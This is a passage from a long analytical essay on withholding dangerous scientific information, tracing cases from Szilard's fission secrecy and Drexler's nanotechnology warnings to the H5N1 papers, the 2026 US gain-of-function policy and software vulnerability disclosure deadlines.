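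Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March with a more careful plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date of receipt but delay printing, so that authors kept credit for their discoveries. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in the four countries. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington laboratory that had also detected neutrons promised support. Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide the important results from military experts.

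Joliot answered that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington experiment. He was mistaken, since the neutrons in that report were a side effect that could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the mistake at once, and Joliot replied that he would publish anyway.

Weart lists several reasons for publishing that members of the French team later recalled. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies of withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible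 if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

The French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later published a study of Szilard by Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the study, blames Joliot's paper for starting nuclear programmes in several countries.

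### The agreement that held

When war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, but the only response, at a meeting in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* to delay a long paper on how to build a reactor. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis already in proof. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication too.

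Szilard could do this only for papers he heard about in advance. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a paper on the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had missed the connection with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already setting up a committee under its research council. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking for papers on fission. His committee cleared harmless ones for publication and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

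The French army was collapsing as Breit wrote, and physicists who had disliked secrecy changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Unlike Szilard, Breit wrote from a respected institution and could rely on a few editors instead of every physicist's restraint. Within weeks his committee controlled what Americans published on fission, without government help.

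Breit's promise about credit mattered to the careers of the physicists who kept quiet. In early 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* two papers on the discovery of plutonium. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from March and April 1946 in which the editor, John Tate, asked whether he could now print them along with other withheld work. Tate had consulted the authors, who wanted to publish, and he thought an official history of the bomb project had already revealed the essentials. A former head of the project's declassification committee told him that the papers belonged to their authors and that he had no legal duty to consult anyone, though doing so would be prudent. Many of the withheld papers appeared that April, and Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize for the plutonium work in 1951.

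Wellerstein traces how control over the bomb's secrets gradually passed from individual scientists who kept silent to review by physicists, then to the civilian government, and finally to the army by 1943. The people who built this system thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but many of the secrets became permanent.

### What the silence denied Germany

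Weart lists several crucial findings that stayed unpublished despite Joliot's paper, including Turner's route to plutonium and a British calculation, also from the spring of 1940, that a bomb needed only a feasible amount of the rare type of uranium. Germany might have learned a good deal from either. The Germans would have learned less from Szilard's reactor paper than he feared, because Werner Heisenberg's group and others in France and the Soviet Union independently reached its main conclusion.

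Historians have argued most about a withheld measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and the student whose thesis Szilard had held back found that carbon absorbs very few, and Fermi reluctantly kept the figure secret. German physicists measured too much absorption in graphite, a form of carbon, and instead chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

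A newer study, *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), makes that less likely. It finds that the German physicist Walther Bothe was right about his own graphite, which contained too much neutron-absorbing boron. According to the physics journal publisher EPJ, Fermi got equally discouraging results in January 1941. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania later that year. Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have needed a source of it.

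In its summary, MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems fair. But when a group suddenly stops publishing on a popular subject, its silence is likely to be noticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for articles on fission and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he wrote to Stalin that the Americans, British and Germans must all be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a programme.

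### Drexler's change of mind

Unlike Szilard, Eric Drexler did not at first need to persuade anyone else to keep quiet. Foresight Institute's *New York Times looks at abuse of nanotechnology* quotes a September 2001 newspaper report saying that when he first imagined machines that could build things atom by atom, he thought he should never tell anyone, in case terrorists got ideas. He then realised that if he could think of these abuses, others could too. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, adds that Drexler later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. Silence would not have kept the idea secret for long, and meanwhile nobody would have been preparing for it.

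Drexler described the machines in *Engines of Creation* and became chairman of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology and tries to prevent its misuse. In a letter to supporters after the attacks of 11 September, Drexler (2001), in *Nanotechnology*, called openness the safest strategy. He pointed to the passengers on the fourth hijacked plane, who learned about the earlier crashes and fought back. He also wanted nanotechnology developed quickly, while a project would still be large, expensive and hard to hide.

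The example of the passengers supports sharing warnings but not publishing designs, because they needed to know what the hijackers intended, not how to hijack a plane. The argument for speed is separate and has an obvious drawback, since moving faster would also make it possible to misuse the technology sooner.

Foresight's guidelines for developers, drawn up around 2000, combined openness with some restriction. Developers were not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Any self-copying machine should depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient, and developers should encrypt its instructions so that a copying error would scramble them instead of producing a mutant. Only people who had agreed to follow the guidelines should have access to the development tools. The guidelines were voluntary, and a terrorist would have ignored them. Drexler admitted in his letter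 that they mainly addressed accidents and that preventing deliberate abuse was harder.

The accident people feared most was a runaway replicator. In *Engines of Creation* Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be about 69 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material. The arithmetic is correct, but whether such machines could find fuel and ingredients in the wild is a separate question.

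In 2003 Reynolds cited an analysis by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and wrote that such a disaster was virtually impossible by accident and quite difficult to cause on purpose. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing does not require free-roaming replicators. They said a factory fixed in place could make the same products from supplied materials and outside instructions, and no part of it could function in the wild. They considered deliberate misuse a greater danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

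The phrase "grey goo" reached Prince Charles and the readers of *Prey*, and people came to associate it with nanotechnology, which at the time consisted mostly of coatings and powders. Warning the public about a speculative danger therefore did some harm. But because Drexler had published his fear, Freitas could examine it and largely refute it. If Drexler had told only a few trusted officials, they might have gone on believing it for much longer.

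### The unilateralist's curse

Drexler worried that other people would have the same idea. The more people who have it, the more likely it is that one of them will publish when he shouldn't, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that *n* researchers each know a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each decides independently and has a probability *p* of wrongly publishing. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, this is about 40% for ten researchers and 92% for fifty, and the researcher who publishes is the one who most overestimated the benefits.

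Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Researchers can discuss the question first, although this may spread the information in dispute. Each researcher can also ask what he would conclude if everyone else had considered the matter and decided against publishing. In their example with four people, each should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error in the estimate, while a researcher on his own could act on any estimated benefit above zero.

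The simplest remedy is to let the group decide, by following existing rules or taking a majority vote. People who cannot safely confer can imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. In the model, even letting the tallest person decide would work, because only one person's errors would then matter. Those who are overruled can keep disagreeing as long as they comply, as Fermi did when he asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

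A rule that lets any one person block publication makes it more likely that useful results will be suppressed. If each of ten reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful result, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this rule to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority vote guards against both suppressing useful results and publishing harmful ones, provided that people's mistakes are independent.

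Researchers' judgements are seldom independent, because they read the same papers and trust the same experts. The table shows how much this matters for ten researchers who each have a 5% chance of being wrong. In the middle row, shared evidence leads them all to the same judgement half the time, and they judge independently the other half.

| How the ten reach their judgements | Chance of wrongly publishing if anyone may publish | Chance if a majority decides |
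|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | Less than 0.001% |
| Together half the time | 23% | 2.5% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when researchers share the same judgements, but so is the remedy of deferring to the group. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon, and all were picturing one made of tons of natural uranium. A vote among leading physicists would probably have gone against Szilard's call for secrecy, so deferring to the majority would have meant publishing. The French refusal to hold back papers is also an imperfect example of the curse, because the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, and Joliot's team was thinking about its funding as well.

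Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might have done harm in the past, since mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now consider progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, and that scientists may need more restraint now that their profession rewards originality. Nobody has counted the successes and failures. The argument for deferring to others is stronger when an action is irreversible and could kill many people. This is true of publishing a method for making a dangerous germ, but seldom of exposing an official lie.

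### MIRI keeps quiet and biologists speak up

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its results inside the organisation by default. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. It feared that some insights would help others build powerful AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without first checking whether each idea was safe to share.

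Two years later MIRI reported that the new research had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. By early 2024 it was prioritizing policy and public communication, and in 2025 two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a popular book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Outsiders have seen too little of the private work to judge whether secrecy kept anything dangerous out of circulation, or whether critics would have found the work's flaws sooner if it had been published. MIRI's large rivals in AI research kept making their own discoveries, so its secrecy could at most have delayed them.

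Biologists who feared "mirror life" chose to warn the public. Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same arrangement. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control it. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. A technical report of about 300 pages set out their reasons.

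The group included researchers who had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They could have quietly dropped the idea, but other laboratories were working towards the same goal without having noticed the danger, much as the Berkeley physicists had in 1940. The group could not ask the whole field to stop without explaining why. The scientists also thought that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, so the warning gave little immediate help to anyone malicious and left time to agree on rules. It may still have given the idea to a government willing to wait. To avoid blocking useful work, the scientists exempted mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which may make good medicines.

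### When "information hazard" ends the discussion

Publishing their reasons allowed other biologists to dispute them. People who withhold information often ask others to trust them without hearing their reasons. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing for people who want to work on biological risks, complain that calling "Info hazard!" "shuts down discussion by fiat". Nobody can ask for the reasons, since the reasons might be hazardous too. They warn that the discussion may move somewhere with no rules, where well-meaning people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

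Careless talk did some good in the early 1970s, when a student in Paul Berg's laboratory told other scientists about plans to combine genes from a tumour virus and bacteria. One of them, Robert Pollack, warned Berg about risks that the laboratory had not fully thought through. If the student had kept the plans confidential, Berg might have heard the objection only after the experiment.

The eleven biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* disagree about secrecy. One says that a few people have used information hazards to gain a great deal of power, and that where their reasoning can be checked, they make too many mistakes to deserve such trust. Another would inform the public only when absolutely necessary, and recalls that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets. That overstates the case, because an American news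 service had written about an explosive chain reaction in February 1939, and what remained secret was that a bomb was practical.

Requiring people to write down their reasons would answer part of the complaint. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a procedure for doing this at its centre on biological threats in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Before a project begins, its leader states on a short form whether it might produce hazardous information. If so, the leader describes who could misuse it, how much harm they could do and what good it might bring. This usually takes less than half an hour. A longer form is due within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. The team repeats both forms before publication to catch anything unexpected.

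The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences may go ahead, but the researchers should publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. In rare cases the recommendation is to stop the project. The working paper warns that the grid handles unlikely disasters badly. The grid can give the same score to a risk of 1% and a risk of 0.01%, although the expected harm from the first is a hundred times greater.

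RAND's managers decide whether to call in a review board for difficult cases, and they can overrule its advice. Outside experts may join the board, which should catch some errors that a team would make on its own. But the procedure does not bind other organisations that might reach the same finding, and the reasons recorded on the forms stay within RAND unless it chooses to release them.

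## Review of biological research before funding and publication

RAND can set rules only for its own staff, but most academic biologists depend on grants, and funders can refuse an experiment or set conditions on it before there is any result to keep secret. Journals and advisory boards usually see the work only after it is finished, when they can do much less.

### From proposal to paper

A researcher writes a proposal for an experiment. The university checks it for safety, and a funder asks other scientists whether it is worth funding. If they think so, the laboratory works on it for months or years. The team talks about the results at meetings and shows drafts to colleagues, then a journal sends the manuscript to referees and publishes it. Somebody can intervene at almost every stage, but at each later stage there is more information to contain and more people have seen it.

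| Stage | Who can step in | What they can do | What already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The researcher and colleagues | Drop or redesign the experiment | An idea |
| Application | The university and the funder | Refuse, or attach conditions | A written proposal |
| Experiment | The university and the funder | Stop the work | Early results, and perhaps a dangerous organism |
| Talks and drafts | The researcher | Say less | A result that the whole team knows |
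| Submission | Editors, referees and government advisers | Reject the paper or ask for cuts | A full account in several people's hands |
| After publication | Nobody | Very little | Copies everywhere |

After an editor cuts a passage from a manuscript, copies remain on the computers of the authors, the referees and the colleagues who read a draft. By then the authors have also spent years on the work and need the publication for their careers, so it is the worst time to ask them for cuts.

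American officials have little power over a finished paper. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for Congress, the government bars publication of fundamental research only when the security concern is serious enough to classify it, and can otherwise only ask for limits on publication.

Reviewing a proposal has a different weakness, because reviewers have to predict what the experiment will show. The proposal describes what the researchers hope to find, but the most worrying result may be one nobody was looking for.

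### After mousepox

Both problems arose with the Australian mousepox paper of 2001. Once the team had its unexpected result, the only decision left was whether to publish it.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, discussed mousepox among other cases. It is usually called the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved discussion before anyone carried them out, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. It recommended that universities' existing safety committees review these experiments first, that scientists and journals make the decisions about publication, and that a national board advise them. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

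In a second report, in 2006, the Academies warned about going further and restricting the flow of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information* quotes their view that such constraints would probably not reduce the risk of misuse, would make it harder for society to protect itself, and were "likely to weaken national and human security." The two reports are compatible because a committee can question an experiment beforehand without restricting what scientists tell one another. But the warning was a prediction about restrictions in general, so it gives an editor little help with a single paper that may be far more dangerous than the rest.

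In June 2007 the new board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response when two papers on bird flu arrived in late 2011.

### Two papers on bird flu

By January 2012 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes an argument over whether those figures exaggerated the danger. The virologist Peter Palese thought they did, because hospitals never saw the mild cases. Osterholm and Kelley replied that the available blood surveys supported a death rate of 30% to 80%. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily between people. If it could, governments had a strong reason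 to spend more on vaccines.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to investigate, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each group produced a version of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* dates the government's review to October, so flu specialists heard the news before any security adviser had read the paper. The press heard it too, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard had already spread, and the reviewers could only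 try to contain the data.

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. The advisory board reviewed both and voted unanimously in December that neither should appear in full. It wanted the authors to report that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which health officials needed to know, but to omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board thought those details could do more harm than the research could do good. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* adds a lesser worry, that other laboratories might copy the experiments and have an accident. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld a publicly funded result on such grounds after submission.

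The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need for the details should still get them. Somebody therefore had to decide which scientists qualified, send them the full text and persuade them not to pass it on. Many of those scientists worked for health services in countries where the virus was circulating. The papers also crossed borders, since the Dutch group had chosen an American journal and the American group a British one.

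No system existed for forwarding the details internationally, and Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". The board later noted that many of the unsolved questions were legal. Even a working system might still have leaked. If 500 scientists had received the text and each had an independent one in a thousand chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 39%.

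### The reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They defended its safety and importance but acknowledged the public controversy over it. The pause covered experiments and did not affect the two manuscripts, but it allowed time for discussion.

The World Health Organization held a meeting about the papers in Geneva that February. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Afterwards 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The American government then asked its board to look at revised versions of both papers.

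The board met in private on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

Members disagreed first about how deadly Fouchier's virus was. The majority thought none of the viruses in the papers was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could quickly turn the research into a weapon. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that Fouchier made clear in his revision that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus was apparently as dangerous as the wild strain it came from, which was known to kill people. Kawaoka's virus worried them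 less because he had worked with milder strains.

They also disagreed about who would benefit. The majority had seen new evidence from the field and thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract people from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

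The majority also feared that the United States would appear to be keeping useful health information from other countries, when preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing what they know. The dissenters agreed that cooperation mattered but doubted that this paper would bring much benefit soon.

Berns's account suggests that the vote was partly about what was feasible. In March, a member who thought that health officials needed the details but the public should not have them could only choose between publishing them and withholding them from everyone. The vote is therefore weak evidence that most of the board had come to regard the details as harmless. Even the majority said the paper should leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both deadly and airborne.

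The board also applied a rather narrow test, favouring publication unless someone could misuse the information directly to create a "significant and near-term risk", or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. But a method that only an expert team could use in 2012 may be usable by many more people twenty years later, as with the published genomes that Lewis and colleagues mention.

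The Dutch government also held that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, for which Fouchier needed a licence. He argued that basic research was exempt but applied anyway, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

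*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The voluntary pause was planned to last 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the scientists extended it and ended it in January 2013, a year after it began, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, which is reassuring but provides little evidence about a risk that everyone expected to be small in any one year.

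### Moving the decision forward

The majority and the dissenters agreed that the review had come too late. The board wrote that such problems should be identified early in the research, rather than after it is finished, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication".

The government's first policy for this review, issued on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its meeting, required funders to check research on fifteen listed agents and toxins for seven kinds of dangerous experiment. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities similar duties. That year the Obama administration also paused funding for certain gain-of-function work on influenza and the lung diseases SARS and MERS. In 2017 a framework replaced the pause with case-by-case review of the riskiest projects, and in 2024 the government combined all these rules into a single policy.

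The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. NIH, in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern" and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed the deadline. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and became public on 28 July.

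### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US government policy uses the two-part test described earlier, which combines seven outcomes with the possibility of serious harm to society. The policy sorts research by how likely those outcomes are and where the work takes place.

| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, which seeks or achieves one of the outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so | Prohibited |
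| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the outcomes | Allowed if a review body finds that it is not in the first category |
| Research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |
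| Purely computational research | Allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

The seven outcomes closely resemble the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, so the main change is that there is no longer a list of agents.

Mousepox was not among the fifteen agents on the 2012 list, so a similar experiment could have gone ahead without this kind of review. The 2026 policy covers any microbe that can harm people, animals or plants, and disrupting a vaccine is one of its seven outcomes. But reviewers would still have had to predict the result, because the policy defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". Even after the mousepox experiment, scientists disagreed about whether its result should have been expected.

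Dropping the list makes it less certain how a project should be classified. A biologist could look up an agent on the old list in a minute. Now somebody has to judge whether a risk is "substantial", which rules the project out, or only "non-trivial", which sends it to review, and the policy gives no percentages for either. Two universities could easily put the same experiment in different categories. The policy is also inconsistent. It allows funding for potential dangerous research after review and requires a plan for reducing the risks, but under its own definition, that plan cannot permit research in either category.

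### Who has to do what

The lead researcher first judges whether a project might fall into either gain-of-function category, and must confirm that judgement in writing before applying for federal money. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five qualified people weigh its risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies the application.

The funding agency then checks these statements. If it wants to fund a project with potential risks, it asks for a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment and protecting the laboratory, its materials and its information. A single national body reviews all this and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. The agency makes the final decision.

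The policy calls the review body independent and bars members with conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, so it is more clearly independent of the researchers than of the agencies. Each year the body may also check up to a quarter of the applications in which researchers reported no concerns. Without these checks, the system would miss projects that researchers had misjudged, because it relies on their judgement.

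Once work starts, the university committee reviews approved projects at least once a year. If the research turns out to be dangerous, the researcher has to stop immediately and tell the university and the funder within 24 hours. Under this rule, they could learn of an unexpected result like the one in the mousepox experiment before it is published, but only after the experiment has produced it.

Researchers who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance affects whether the government pays. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, a false statement could therefore lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

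The penalties cover failing to recognise a danger as well as failing to report one. That should make researchers more careful, but it may also make them less willing to admit a late discovery, because they could be asked why they had not noticed the danger sooner. Laboratory workers already hide accidents for similar reasons. Agencies could reduce the problem by promising leniency to anyone who reports promptly, but the policy does not require them to.

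### Publication and computer models

The policy requires much less of journals. Authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter if a journal requests it. Editors "could consider" a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research, but the policy gives nobody a new power to block a paper.

Funders can still influence publication indirectly. The plan for reducing risks can include warning a publisher before submission and other limits on sharing information, and the agency can make these a condition of the grant. Researchers would then know the restrictions before they started, which is fairer than telling them after the work is done. Setting restrictions early might also have spared the advisory board some trouble in 2011. But the policy provides no way to give withheld details to selected scientists, which the board called a critical need in 2012.

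The review body reports to the public each year, and funding agencies send annual reports to the White House. The agencies' reports include what universities have told them about risky research funded by other sources.

Research done on computers is regulated much less strictly. A scientist may use federal money to design a dangerous organism with software, and the ban applies only when a proposal includes plans to make it. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's position that an information hazard can count as serious harm, because a published design could help someone else make the organism. The exemption does protect much useful work, such as predicting how viruses will evolve, and computer work carries no risk of a laboratory escape.

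Officials know about the gap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned in its AI plan a year earlier that AI could help people make harmful pathogens. For now, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

The other large gap is privately funded research. A company that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal money. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further action by Congress.

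### A mixed reception

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the policy and thinks it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He approves of putting responsibility on lead researchers, because they understand their experiments better than any official does. He also likes that the paperwork will force them to stop and think.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions are too broad and that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Wain-Hobson dismisses these objections as a profession defending its privileges, because most of the prohibited categories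 have been familiar since the Fink report. His point answers the complaint that the categories are new, but the Fink committee wanted scientists to discuss such experiments, whereas the government now refuses to fund them.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, was uneasy too. He said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it, according to a *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In the same report, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said she thought the aim was to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Vague rules with heavy penalties can have that effect even if nobody intends it, and Wain-Hobson asks why NIH would want to discourage a field it funds.

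Much of this depends on guidance that agencies have yet to write. One part of the policy sets a deadline of 120 days, which passed on 17 November 2026, and another sets one of 180 days, which falls on 16 January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed NIH's guidance as forthcoming, and it did not appear to have been issued by early December.

### What control costs

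The 2013 briefing for Congress warned that tighter controls might reduce the number and quality of studies, but such warnings seldom include figures. Dias, Reyes-González and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the effect of American laws that restricted who could handle certain dangerous pathogens, passed after the anthrax letters of 2001. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules changed, and compared the counts with those for an unregulated bacterium.

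After 2002, more scientists published on both regulated pathogens, and more institutions worked together. But authors left the field faster than they left research on the unregulated bacterium, and the funding spent per paper became two to five times as high.

That probably overstates the cost of the rules. Funding for biodefence rose steeply in the same years, and a sudden increase in funding tends to produce fewer papers per dollar in any field because some of the money goes to new buildings, equipment and less experienced teams. Some of the biodefence money also went into vaccines and drugs, which may be worth more than the papers they produce. Still, if even a fraction of the increase in cost per paper came from the rules, they added a substantial cost that would not have shown up in a count of papers alone.

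Under the 2026 policy, many more scientists will have to check their work, though for most the check should be quick. NIH receives roughly 50,000 applications for research grants a year. If each took half an hour to check, as RAND's short form does, the checks would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about fourteen people. The larger burden falls on the few projects that officials stop while they decide what to do. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, and some have been waiting since June 2025.

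## Giving information or access to some people first

In 2012 the American biosecurity board wanted health officials to read the full bird flu papers while the public read a shortened version, but no agency would run such a scheme. Computer-security researchers had for years made similar arrangements, telling the people who could fix a flaw in a program before telling everyone else. Recently, biologists have tried giving some people access to sensitive data first, and AI companies have tried the same with whole models.

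Tiered access of this kind takes a lot of administration. Somebody has to identify the sensitive material, because restricting the rest only hinders honest users, and then check who is asking for it and why. People given access have to accept terms, such as not passing anything on. The keeper has to log what they receive or do, or nobody will be able to trace a leak. Somebody also has to decide when the restriction ends, or it may become permanent, as it did for many wartime nuclear secrets.

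### Deadlines for software flaws

The most common form is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who reports a software flaw and the software's maker agree on when to publish the details, and the maker writes a patch first so that users can protect themselves. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a handbook from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that other people can also find the flaws in a maker's products. If a maker hides a flaw and an attacker finds it, users are defenceless because they don't know they need to act.

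The agreed date matters because a maker with unlimited time may never fix the flaw. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes a flaw 45 days after it receives the report, whether or not a patch exists. It makes exceptions, for instance when attackers are already using the flaw. Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

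Patches often pass through several companies, since one firm repairs a component and another has to build the repair into its own product. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's rules, argued that a flaw is fixed for users only when they have installed the update. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero names the maker it notified and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but still withholds the details. Companies further down the chain can then prepare, but attackers also learn where to look. In Bostrom's terms this is an attention hazard, though probably a mild one, because every large program has flaws.

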